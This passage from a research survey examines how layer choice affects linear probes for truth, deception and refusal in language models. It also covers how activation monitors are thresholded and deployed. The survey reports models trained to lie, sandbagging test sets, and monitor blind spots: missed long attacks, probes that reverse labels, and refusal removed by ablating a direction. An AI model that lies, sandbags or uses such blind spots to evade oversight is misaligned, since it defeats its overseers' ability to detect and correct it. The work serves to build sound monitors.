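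The difference is larger in Gemma's late layers. Between layers 24 and 32, accuracy falls by more than 12 points under the deceptive instruction and hardly changes under the honest one. The statements and the type of probe are the same, so the instruction must have changed the late activations. Gemma has 42 layers and the results stop at layer 32, so it is unclear whether accuracy recovers after that.

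These profiles cannot show whether a layer represents the truth or the requested answer. Under the deceptive instruction, the requested answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe trained to predict the truth would have had the same accuracy. Reversing every label only changes the probe's weights from $w$ to $-w$. Long and colleagues conclude that the models keep the facts intact and switch the answer in later layers, but they trained a separate probe for each instruction, and each could have learned a different direction. Applying the honest-instruction probe to the deceptive prompts would be a better test. The probe would predict the requested answer if it tracks that answer, and the opposite if it tracks truth.

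A second comparison was possible with the same data. Under the deceptive instruction, Llama still gave the correct answer for 10 per cent of plain statements and 32 per cent of negated ones. The probe's scores on those statements would show whether it matches the answer the instruction requested or the one Llama gave.

### When two labels always agree

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which the requested answer is sometimes false. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell allies the bit and rivals the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial, so the letter alone doesn't reveal which bit the model reported or whether the report is true.

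| User | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

On ally trials the two labels are identical, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A truth probe and a requested-answer probe trained on those trials are the same probe. On rival trials the labels are opposites, so a pair that the probe ranks correctly for one label is ranked wrongly for the other, and

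$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{requested answer}} = 1.$$

A truth score of 0 on rival trials is therefore a perfect score for the requested answer.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Llama-3.1-8B until it lied to every rival, then trained a probe at each layer on ally trials only. On rival trials, the probes' AUROC for truth was 1.000 at layers 10 to 13, 0.000 at layers 18 to 21, and 0.056 at layer 32. Gemma-2-9B showed a similar drop at later layers. In one training run, its AUROC was 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.000 from layer 29 to layer 42.

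The truth can still be recovered from the later layers, even where the ally-trained probe predicted the opposite bit. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 in the final layer of both models, and in Gemma from layer 4 onwards. These probes had about twice as many training examples, so Jayabahu cannot say how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

The word "not" causes a similar reversal in early layers, and mixed training data fixes that one too. In the game, the rival causes the reversal, and it appears in the later layers, presumably because the model has by then turned the bit into an answer. A layer can therefore be reliable under one kind of relabelling and unreliable under another.

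The failure also depends on what the model learned to do. With a different step size and batch size, the same Llama model learned to give every rival the same answer, regardless of the bit's value. The final-layer probe trained on allies then scored 0.815 on rivals.

Even at a fixed layer, the training prompt can determine which label a probe tracks. Jayabahu gave an untrained copy of Llama differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and, for each wording, trained a new final-layer probe on ally trials. The new probes' truth scores on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe trained on one reference wording scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all the others. For one wording, the new probe and the reference probe both scored perfectly on ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. A researcher who trained a new probe for each prompt might have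 reported that the model's representation of truth had changed, when much of the difference came from the probes.

### Instructions to lie, lies and roles

Many deception probes learn from pairs of prompts, one asking for honesty and one for deception. If $d_{\text{h}}$ and $d_{\text{d}}$ are the rates at which the model lies under each, the label "this prompt asks for a lie" agrees with the label "the model lied" in a share

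$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_{\text{h}}) + d_{\text{d}}\right]$$

of cases, for equal numbers of each prompt and questions where the deceptive one calls for a lie. In Jayabahu's game, Llama lied 11.8 per cent of the time under the honest prompt and 68.8 per cent under the deceptive one, so $\gamma$ is 0.785. Gemma obeyed both prompts every time. Its $\gamma$ is 1, and no test on that data can tell a lie detector from a detector of instructions.

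Some studies supply the model's statements instead of having it generate them. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains its probes on the same factual statements under honest and dishonest prompts, and concludes that they detect intent, not content. Because the wording is identical, as in Bajwa and Poesio's data, the probes can't be detecting content. But the labels fit "the prompt asks for deception" as well as "the model intends to deceive", so the study's choice of layer 20, after trying layers 20, 25 and 31, could reflect either.

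Jayabahu tested the method with inserted replies that gave no value for the bit, so none of them contained a lie. Probes still distinguished the two instructions, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.95 on new wordings and new trials. When the model wrote its own answers under a deceptive instruction, similar probes did not consistently separate lies from refusals to lie. The scores were 0.607 and 0.080 for the two wordings with enough cases of both.

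Role-play separates factual truth from what a character would say. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared false statements that a historical figure would have accepted with false ones on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. For Darwin, one of the accepted statements is that the luminiferous aether transmits light. They rescaled the truth probe's scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones 1. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.3 70B answered questions about its identity in character 98 per cent of the time, but the probe still mostly tracked present-day truth. The false statements its character would have accepted averaged 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before fine-tuning.

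Jayabahu's late-layer probes, by contrast, tracked the requested answer. The choice of token may explain the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues read the end of a statement in the user's message, where the model has no answer to prepare, while Jayabahu read the token just before the model's answer. If so, the finding that late layers track the answer applies only to that token position. The training also differed, and rewarding a model for lying may change it more than training it on examples of a character's speech.

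### Statements the model knows nothing about

A probe with only two labels has to place every statement on a scale between them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested such probes on statements about invented things, such as a city called Staakess in a country called Marbate. Across 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, they let the probes abstain when confidence was low, but the probes still often confidently labelled these statements true or false.

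Their alternative trains three probes, one each for true, false and neither, and combines the scores. It also reads every token of a statement instead of only the last. It classified statements better than the two-way probes and transferred better to new topics, so the models' activations do contain a third signal. The meaning of that signal is less certain, because the statements in the training data that the model has no knowledge of are always the ones that contain an invented name, and the probes could be detecting either property. Real but obscure facts would help to separate the two, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call for more natural examples.

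They also conclude that truth and falsehood are not opposites, because the directions of the true and false probes have a cosine similarity well above −1. Part of this follows from the labels. Each probe separates one class from everything else. Put the averages of the three classes at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with $m_k$ the position of class $k$ relative to the centre. The direction from the other two classes towards class $k$ is

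$$m_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq k} m_j = \tfrac{3}{2}\, m_k,$$

and any two such directions have a cosine of −0.5. Yet true and false statements still lie at opposite ends of a straight line. The "everything else" also includes words that come before the statement has a truth value, which gives the true and false probes another reason to point partly the same way. The cosine therefore can't establish that the model treats falsehood as something other than the reverse of truth.

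The labels also affect which layer is best. A two-way probe may peak at the layer where the model best separates familiar truths from familiar falsehoods. A three-way probe must also separate familiar statements from unfamiliar ones, and that extra task alone could change its best layer.

### Harmful requests and refused requests

Refusal research has an aliasing problem of its own. A well-behaved chat model refuses nearly all harmful requests and answers nearly all harmless ones, so the mean difference between them could represent the harmfulness of the request, the decision to refuse, or a mixture. Only the mismatched cases tell them apart:

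| | Model refuses | Model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Labels agree | Labels disagree |
| Harmless request | Labels disagree | Labels agree |

Siu and colleagues instructed models to refuse everything, so the models refused many harmless requests too. When the training prompts included this instruction, the mean difference mainly captured harmfulness, and the chosen layer or token nearly always changed. This suggests that harmfulness and refusal are best read in different places, but the instruction also changed the prompts, which can change the chosen layer by itself.

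In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) cite related work suggesting that safety directions may already be present in earlier layers and at the last token of the request. They instead read the token just before the reply, where the model's response is probably already determined. The two labels may be hard to separate at that token even with better data.

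Their own experiments split refusal by reason, using eleven sets of prompts that covered harmful requests, hate speech, professional advice, questions with missing information, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. Each set gave one direction, the difference between the mean activations for 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Ten of the eleven sets drew their harmless prompts from the same pool, which probably made the directions look more alike than they are.

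Steering along any of the eleven directions had nearly the same effect. Stronger steering made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for more information. Removing a direction was more selective. Without the direction for safety refusals, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests but still refused about 30 to 50 per cent of the prompts that were unclear or beyond their abilities. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all eleven sets suppressed refusal much more broadly.

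The finding that refusal depends on a single direction therefore holds up best for harmful requests, which Arditi and colleagues studied. It is still unclear whether different reasons for refusal have different best layers, because within each model Joad and colleagues used the same layers for all eleven directions. In Llama-3-8B, for example, they added each direction at layer 16 and removed it at layer 12.

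### A finding about the model or about the labels?

A difference in best layer between two probes is evidence about the model only if both probes use the same activations, their labels disagree on some training examples, and the difference is larger than noise would explain. Comparisons between papers nearly always fail the first condition. Other comparisons fail the last. For example, LLaMA's best layers for truthfulness and for not knowing an answer are far apart, but the scores used to pick them are nearly tied.

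Jayabahu's game meets the first two conditions. In a Mistral-7B model trained on it, probes for the letter the game required improved with depth and reached 0.975 in the final layer, where probes for the secret bit scored 1.000. The letters change from trial to trial, so the two labels are nearly independent, and both sets of probes used the same activations. The letter's late rise is therefore a finding about the model. The rise makes sense because the model must combine the bit, the user's role and the code before it can choose a letter.

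The best layer for the same label can also change when the model has to work out the answer. In another version of the game, the model had to infer the bit from the number of items in two queues, using a rule such as "the bit is 1 if the first queue is shorter". In Gemma-2-9B, probes trained on allies and rivals together stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only later, whereas they could read a directly stated bit by layer 4. Both could be called "truth probes", but the early one may only be reading a copy of the prompt. Comparing it with a deception probe at layer 20 would therefore provide little evidence about whether the model represents truth before deception.

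The layers used in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* are consistent with this. On Llama 3.3 70B, two probes based on the same earlier truth research, one for truth and one for lies, used layers 18 and 20. Three deception probes based on the work of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used layers 21, 22 and 36. The training data seem to matter at least as much as the label. The probe at layer 36 scored 0.956 for correctness in one evaluation and 0.000 in another, so a probe can reverse the label even at the layer chosen for the main results.

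## What does an unstable layer choice mean for monitoring AI systems?

If several layers would raise the same alarms in use, a monitor can read any of them. The choice becomes dangerous when layers that scored about the same on the test data perform differently on a new kind of input. Deception probes often fail badly on new data. In the studies so far, the training examples seem to matter much more than the layer, but those studies compared few layers.

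### From a score to an action

An activation monitor consists of a layer, a probe, a threshold and an action. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. While the model processes a request, the system copies the activations after one fixed layer in the middle of the network. A probe scores the tokens and combines the scores into a number $s$ between 0 and 1. If $s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the system applies a safeguard instead of simply continuing with the reply. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Having a second, equally capable model check every request could double the computation.

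The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and misses. Kramár and colleagues choose it on validation data, by minimizing a weighted average of the error rates $e_i$ on several datasets:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. Nearly all requests are ordinary, so even a low false-alarm rate would disturb many users.

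A system can also use two thresholds and send the uncertain cases to a larger model:

$$\text{action}(s) = \begin{cases} \text{continue} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask a larger model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{apply the safeguard} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

Kramár and colleagues measured a lower error when they sent about 8 per cent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash than when they used the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty was large. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic. A linear probe screens every exchange, and suspicious ones go to a second stage that combines the probe with a separate classifier. In a trial, the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic.

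In this arrangement, the larger model can overturn the probe's false alarms, but it never receives requests that score below $\tau_1$, so any attack among them goes undetected.

### Equal AUROC, unequal catch rates

AUROC summarizes a probe's performance over all possible thresholds, but a monitor uses only one or two. Two layers can therefore tie on AUROC and still differ as monitors. In the following illustrative example, honest answers have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at both layers. Deceptive answers have mean $m$ and standard deviation $d$. Then

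$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+d^2}}\right), \qquad \text{share caught} = \Phi\left(\frac{m - \tau}{d}\right).$$

A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent at either layer.

| Illustrative values | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of deceptive answers | 2.33 | 3.68 |
| Standard deviation of their scores | 1 | 2 |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Deceptive answers caught at 1% false alarms | 50% | 75% |
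| Deceptive answers caught at 20% false alarms | 93% | 92% |

Deceptive answers' scores are more spread out at layer B. More of them lie far above the threshold, but more also lie among the lowest honest scores, and the two effects cancel in the AUROC. If one answer in a thousand were deceptive, a million answers would produce about 10,000 false alarms at either layer. A monitor at layer A would catch 500 of the 1,000 deceptive answers, and one at layer B would catch 750. At a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, however, the monitor at layer A would catch slightly more.

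A near-tie in AUROC is weak evidence that two probes have similar catch rates. Bajwa and Poesio tested several probes for high-stakes situations at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A mean-difference probe that averaged over tokens had an AUROC of 0.962 and caught 39.8 per cent of high-stakes cases at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A logistic regression on the last token had an AUROC of 0.968 and caught 68.4 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. These probes differ in type and in the tokens they read, so the result doesn't show that two layers would differ as much.

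Catch rates at low false-alarm rates are also harder to measure, because they depend on the few honest examples with the highest scores. Bajwa and Poesio had 500 low-stakes test examples, so a rate of 1 per cent allows only five false alarms. A team with 100 honest examples might set the threshold at the highest honest score. The false-alarm rate on fresh data from the same source would average about 1 per cent, but for one in ten such sets of 100 it would fall outside the range from 0.05 to 3 per cent. A layer could appear to catch more deception only because its threshold happened to be set too low.

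New data can change both a probe's detection rate and its false-alarm rate. Bajwa and Poesio's best high-stakes probe caught 94.4 per cent of cases on data like its training set but 7.3 per cent in real conversations, where its AUROC was still 0.755. Both detection rates use a threshold reset on each dataset to give 1 per cent false alarms. A deployed monitor keeps its old threshold, so its false-alarm rate can change as well. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tested raised false alarms on 1.12 per cent of short ordinary requests and 82.14 per cent of long ones.

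### Harmless ties, hidden risks and model updates

For someone running a monitor, a change in the best layer can mean three different things:

| Case | What happens to the layers | What it means for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tie | They score equally on the test data and on new data | Any of them will do |
| Hidden risk | They score equally on the test data, but one fails on new data | The choice decides whether the monitor works, and the test data can't guide it |
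| Model update | The best layer in the old model is not the best in the new one | The operator has to rebuild the monitor |

When a tie between layers is harmless, the best-scoring layer may change with every new sample, but the monitor raises nearly the same alarms. For example, truth probes from Llama-2-13b-chat transferred about equally well from many layers.

Some early-layer probes do as well as middle-layer ones on affirmative statements but get statements containing "not" backwards. A monitor using such a probe would raise alarms about true negated statements and let false ones through, and testing it only on affirmative statements would not reveal the problem.

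Kramár and colleagues found a similar problem with random seeds. They trained each kind of probe with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss. Another seed often did much better on the test data, which they had deliberately made different from the validation data. All of these probes used the same layer, so validation data can fail to identify the best probe even when the layer is fixed.

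After a model update, an old monitor can fail without producing an error. If the new model has the same number of layers and activation size, the old probe still runs and returns scores. Those scores may remain useful if the developer only trained the same base model further. After a new pretraining run, they would probably mean very little, since refusal directions from separate runs were almost exactly at right angles. Even if the best layer had the same number, the operator would still have to retrain the probe and reset the threshold.

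Wu and Wei point out that each new model needs its own probe, and they include new labels in the work this requires. The amount of new labelling depends on the property the probe detects. A statement such as "Paris is in France" is still true after a model update, so a team can run its old labelled statements through the new model. A probe for the model's own lies needs new examples, because the new model will write different answers and may lie in different situations.

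Where new labels are necessary, probes on larger models need fewer. Wu and Wei's all-layer truth probe needed about 17,000 labels to reach an AUROC of 0.90 on the Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, but only 2,900 on the one with 72 billion. On the models with up to 7 billion parameters, it did not reach that score even with a million labels. Trends fitted to smaller models of the same family also predicted the next model's AUROC to within 0.02 in 72 per cent of cases. A team can therefore estimate how well a rebuilt probe will work, but can't use this forecast to choose which layer to read.

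### Deception probes on new data

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* compared the effect of the layer with that of other choices. The researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the wording of the honest and dishonest instructions, the facts in the training data, the tokens and the layer (20, 25 or 31). They measured how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained, and repeated the sweep on Llama-3.3-70B.

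| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Variance is measured in squared units, which exaggerates the contrast. In standard deviations, the layer's effect in Gemma was about a fifth as large as the wording's. The shares of variance also depend on which options the researchers included. For example, adding a few useless instructions would lower the layer's share without making the layers any more alike. The comparison doesn't cover early layers, because all three Gemma layers lie between about half and three quarters of the network's depth. The validation data had only 150 answers, from three datasets. A layer that did better on one dataset and worse on another could still have a small average effect.

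The study then fixed layer 20 and used ten test sets of deceptive and honest answers. Several of them come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, including one about deliberately underperforming on capability tests, or sandbagging. The standard probe uses their default instructions, which tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. The targeted probes use instructions about a specific type of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The study gives exact AUROCs for five of the sets:

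| Test set | Standard probe | Best targeted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a false claim | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie when questioned | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying under pressure about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

With the layer unchanged, the standard probe's AUROC ranges from nearly perfect to below chance across test sets. The lowest value is about three standard errors below 0.5, so the probe does tend to rank honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones in that set. One example suggests why. The model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company, and the standard probe flagged its truthful answer as deceptive when an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes. The researchers suggest that the probe may respond to a mismatch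 between the answer and the role, in which case it would be right only when the role calls for honesty.

The targeted probes' scores are somewhat too high because the researchers chose the best probe for each test set using that same set. To check how stable this choice was, they repeatedly split each set in half and chose the best of 16 probes on one half. That probe also came first on the other half 45 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for a random choice. The choice of instructions is therefore partly stable, and it matters much more than the choice among tied layers.

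Layer 20 contained the information that the standard probe failed to use. When the researchers trained probes on part of each test set, the AUROC on the rest was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten sets. An operator who saw 0.374 might have needed a differently trained probe rather than a better layer.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found the same problem in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used layer 15, where Ying and colleagues had found the best transfer between kinds of truth. Their training data and all three test sets come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. A probe trained on role-playing scenarios had AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading sets and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the test domains reached at least 0.936 on both insider-trading sets and 0.869 on sandbagging.

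Yoo and Skapars then restricted the role-play probe to a small subset of the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most. They fitted the probe's weights only on role-play data, but used labelled examples from the test domain to search for a subset that transferred well. With 8 to 15 directions on average, depending on the test set, AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading set and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging.

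A real monitor would not have those labelled examples, so Yoo and Skapars instead had a language model describe what each direction seemed to represent and judge whether it would apply in other situations. A probe using the 19 best-rated directions had an AUROC of 0.881 on insider trading but only 0.662 on sandbagging. Changing the directions available to a probe at one layer changed its AUROC by up to about 0.2, far more than the gaps between tied layers on ordinary test data. The study used a single layer, so it doesn't show whether a probe at another layer would have transferred better without selecting directions.

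Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes showed the clearest tie between layers. Every layer from 11 to 20 had a cross-validated AUROC of at least 0.996, and their tie-breaking rule selected layer 12. On role-playing data from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the best probe at layer 12 had an AUROC of 0.706 and caught 7.8 per cent of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. On another new dataset, where the answers were identical and only the background information made them deceptive, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.974. They tested only layer 12 on these datasets, so we can't tell whether choosing another of the tied layers would have changed how well the probe detected deception.

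Monitors for misuse fail in similar ways. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that often ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 13.69 per cent of short attacks and 99.13 per cent of long ones. Averaging dilutes a harmful passage when the rest of the prompt is harmless. A probe that took the highest average over short stretches of text missed only 3.03 per cent of the long attacks. Both probes read the same layer, so the improvement came from how the second probe combined tokens, together with other changes to it.

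### Reading every layer at once

A monitor can avoid choosing a layer by reading them all. Cunningham and colleagues describe a probe that joins the activations of several layers into one long vector, and Wu and Wei apply this to every layer. For token $t$, the score before smoothing is

$$z_t = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w^{(\ell)} \cdot \tilde{h}_t^{(\ell)} + b,$$

where $\tilde{h}_t^{(\ell)}$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, rescaled so that layers with large numbers don't dominate. Training decides how much each layer contributes. The probe smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens and takes the highest value as the score for the whole text.

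Wu and Wei compared this all-layer probe with a logistic regression on the last token at one layer, chosen separately for each random seed. They tested both on the same 36,000 true and false statements. With few labels, the single-layer probe did better on all seven Qwen2.5 models. Its largest lead was 0.28 AUROC, with 32 labels on the 72-billion-parameter model. The all-layer probe first led at 10,000 labels on the three largest models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. With a million labels, its lead was 0.08 AUROC on the smallest model and below 0.005 on the two largest.

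The number of weights probably explains much of the early gap. On the largest model, the all-layer probe has 655,360 weights and the single-layer probe has 8,192. With only 32 labels, many settings of either probe's weights fit the training data, but the larger probe has far more settings that fit and then fail on other statements. Reading all layers is therefore least useful when labels are scarce, which is also when the choice of a single layer is least certain. Another option is to average separate probes from all layers, as *HalluTracer* does, but this still requires training a probe for every layer.

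The comparison also varied the number of tokens, since the all-layer probe scores many and the single-layer probe reads only the last. Wu and Wei tested the effect of tokens separately by letting a single-layer probe learn how much weight to give each of the last 64. With 10,000 labels, this raised AUROC by 0.046, 0.040 and 0.025 on the models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. With the same number of labels, the all-layer probe was still behind the last-token probe on the first two models and had only just overtaken it on the third. A single-layer probe that reads more tokens may therefore have been the best of the three, although Wu and Wei scored it on a smaller test set. Cunningham and colleagues provide more direct evidence for reading many layers, as their probe performed worse with fewer layers when the refusal rate was fixed at 0.1 per cent.

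Reading every layer doesn't stop a probe from learning the wrong label. Suppose an early layer contains the truth, $u$, and a late layer contains the answer the prompt asks for, $v$, each equal to 1 or −1. A probe that reads both computes

$$z = w_{\text{early}}\,u + w_{\text{late}}\,v.$$

If the requested answer is always true in the training data, then $u = v$ and $z = (w_{\text{early}} + w_{\text{late}})\,u$. Any weights with a positive sum classify every training example correctly. When the prompt asks for a lie, $v = -u$ and the score becomes $(w_{\text{early}} - w_{\text{late}})\,u$. The probe then detects truth only if the early weight is larger, and training on these data does not ensure that it is. Jayabahu's game has this structure when the training data contain only allies. The problem can be solved by adding rivals to the data, but not by adding layers.

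### How much does the layer matter for oversight?

Someone running a monitor could reasonably ignore the instability, because the monitor's job is to catch bad outputs, and it can do that without anyone knowing where the model represents truth. Kramár and colleagues used a layer from the middle of the network and focused on the training data and on how to combine tokens. Their selected probe had a weighted test error of 2.64 per cent, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of using Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier, which had an error of 2.04 per cent. Choosing the wrong one of two nearly tied layers typically lowers AUROC by a few thousandths at most. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, rewording the training instructions mattered far more than moving between three layers. On this view, collecting more varied examples is a better use of a team's time than searching for the best layer.

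The instability matters for monitoring because it can cause errors that nobody notices. People can review alarms and correct the false ones, but a deceptive answer with a low score raises no alarm, so an operator may never learn that the chosen layer fails on some kind of lie. Avoiding the early layers does not guarantee reliable scores either, since the reversed probes in Jayabahu's game were more than halfway through the network.

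The first argument is convincing for monitors whose operators can keep collecting and labelling realistic examples, as they often can with harmful requests. It is weaker for deception, where real cases are rare, labels depend on what the model knows or intends, and results on different test sets range from nearly perfect to worse than guessing. The training data still look like the first thing to fix, since probes trained on the right examples did well at the same layers. But none of the three deception studies reports what share of lies probes at each layer catch on new data at a fixed false-alarm rate, so nobody knows whether a monitor one or two layers away would have caught the lies these probes missed.

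## How should a claim about layers be tested and reported?

To test a claim about a layer, researchers should rerun their whole procedure, including the choice of layer, and score the result on data not used to make that choice. They should then report every layer that might be the best, not only the one with the highest score. The steps below are in the order a team would take them, because the early ones lose their value once the team has seen the scores.

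### Write the claim down first

The team should first say which claim it is testing: that truth is readable at layer 14, that it is most readable there, that it first becomes readable there, or that the model uses it there.

Before testing, the team should write a plan that fixes the candidate layers, token, probe type, label, metric, any threshold and the tie-breaking rule, since changing any of them can change the result. The team should also state in the plan how it numbers layers. If the result is meant for a monitor, the metric should be the catch rate at a chosen false-alarm rate. Chang and colleagues showed that such a plan is practical by registering layer 13 before testing it on new models.

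Publishing a dated plan helps readers check whether a layer was chosen before the results were seen. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) probed language models for wrong answers to questions about company accounts and read every model at two thirds of its depth. Wang says that this depth was fixed in advance, but also mentions a sweep over layers "behind" the choice, so readers can't tell how much the results influenced the choice.

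### Keep related examples together

Datasets often contain several answers to one question, or several statements about one city. If a team divides them at random by row, related examples end up in both the training and the test data. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) works out how often this happens with ten answers per question and a random 75/25 split. The chance that a question has answers on both sides is

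$$1 - 0.75^{10} - 0.25^{10} \approx 0.944.$$

A probe can then gain accuracy by recognizing the question. In one of Wang's datasets, 1,138 questions come from 278 documents, and splitting them at random raised AUROC by up to 0.03, more than the gap between most layers on a plateau. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that the same mistake had inflated its earlier results.

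Leakage may also change which layer scores highest. It should raise scores most at the layers where a question or a name is easiest to recognize, which are probably early ones. The team should therefore split the data into training and test sets by question, document or entity, so that, for example, every statement about Paris is in the same set.

### Choose the layer on one part and score it on another

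Nested cross-validation separates choosing a layer from scoring it. The team divides the data into $K$ parts and sets one aside. It runs an ordinary cross-validation on the rest to choose a layer, trains a probe at that layer on all the rest, and scores it on the part set aside. It repeats this for each part and averages the scores:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{nested}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k\big(\hat{\ell}_k\big),$$

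where $\hat{\ell}_k$ is the layer chosen without part $k$, and $A_k$ is the AUROC on part $k$. The chosen layers can differ between parts, so the average describes the whole procedure of choosing a layer and training a probe there. It doesn't describe any single layer.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, showed that error estimates can be too low without the outer loop. They simulated gene measurements for 40 samples in two classes, with 6,000 measurements per sample and no real difference between the classes. They tuned a classifier by cross-validation and recorded the cross-validation error of its best setting. This error was below 30 per cent in 38 per cent of the simulated datasets, although the classifiers did no better than chance on new samples. Nested cross-validation gave estimates close to the true error.

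The bias can be tiny with plenty of data. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which detects made-up content in 2,700 test responses, chose the best of 84 settings on a random half of the responses and scored it on the other half. Over 400 splits, the winner's score was too high by only 0.002 AUROC. The bias may not be as small with only a few hundred statements.

### Rerun the choice and count the winners

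The next step is to bootstrap the questions, rerunning the whole procedure on each sample and recording which layer performs best. After 200 rounds, the team can report how often each layer performed best. Because a bootstrap sample contains some questions more than once, all copies of a question must stay together in either training or validation to prevent leakage between the two.

Similar layers split the wins, so the share of rounds a layer wins is not the probability that it is the best. Suppose layers 12 to 16 have almost identical scores that rise and fall together from sample to sample, while layer 25 is slightly worse but varies independently. Layer 25, the worst of the six, might then win 40 per cent of the rounds, while each of the others wins 12 per cent.

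### Report every layer that might be the best

The team therefore also needs to compare the scores themselves. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, developed a method for this in economics, where they used it to compare inflation forecasts. Applied to layers, it starts with a set $M$ containing all the candidates and computes for each layer

$$t_\ell = \frac{\bar{A}_M - \hat{A}_\ell}{\widehat{\mathrm{SE}}\big(\bar{A}_M - \hat{A}_\ell\big)},$$

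where $\hat{A}_\ell$ is the layer's score and $\bar{A}_M$ the average score in the set. A large $t_\ell$ means that the layer is clearly worse than average. The method then repeats two steps:

1. Test whether all the layers in the set could be equally good, by comparing the largest $t_\ell$ with the values that resampling would produce if there were no real differences.
2. If it is larger than 95 per cent of those values, remove that layer and test again. Otherwise stop.

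The layers that remain are the model confidence set. With enough data, this set contains all the truly best layers at least 95 per cent of the time, even though running many tests usually produces more false alarms. With that much data, the procedure removes the worse layers first, so it can wrongly remove a best layer only after the worse ones are gone. The first test at that point has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding a difference, and if it finds none, the procedure stops.

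With little data the set is large, possibly all 32 layers, which is the right result when the scores can't separate them. A layer's presence in the set means only that the data can't rule out its being as good as the winner. A team that wants to call two layers interchangeable should therefore also report how large the gap between them could plausibly be.

The original method compares average losses, such as forecast errors, whereas AUROC depends on pairs of examples. The simplest adaptation is to recompute every layer's AUROC in each resample. Using tested software, such as *The Model Confidence Set package for R* (2014), is also safer. Hansen, Nason and Lunde (2014) issued a correction because a programming error had paired one test with another test's removal rule in some of their own results. *Cross-Validation with Confidence* (2017) builds a similar set directly from cross-validation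 scores. *Cross-validation* (2021) found cases where ordinary error bars around such scores missed the true value two to three times as often as they should.

### Leave out whole datasets

All these steps can succeed on one dataset and still give a layer that fails on the next. To test for this, researchers train the probe on all datasets but one, score it on the one left out, and repeat for each dataset. Sturgeon and colleagues published a layer profile of this kind for Llama 3.3 70B, with probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements. Their table covers eight of the model's 80 layers:

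| Layer | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC on left-out datasets | 0.841 | 0.759 | 0.779 | 0.729 | 0.708 | 0.801 | 0.852 | 0.700 |
| Effect of role-play | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.11 |
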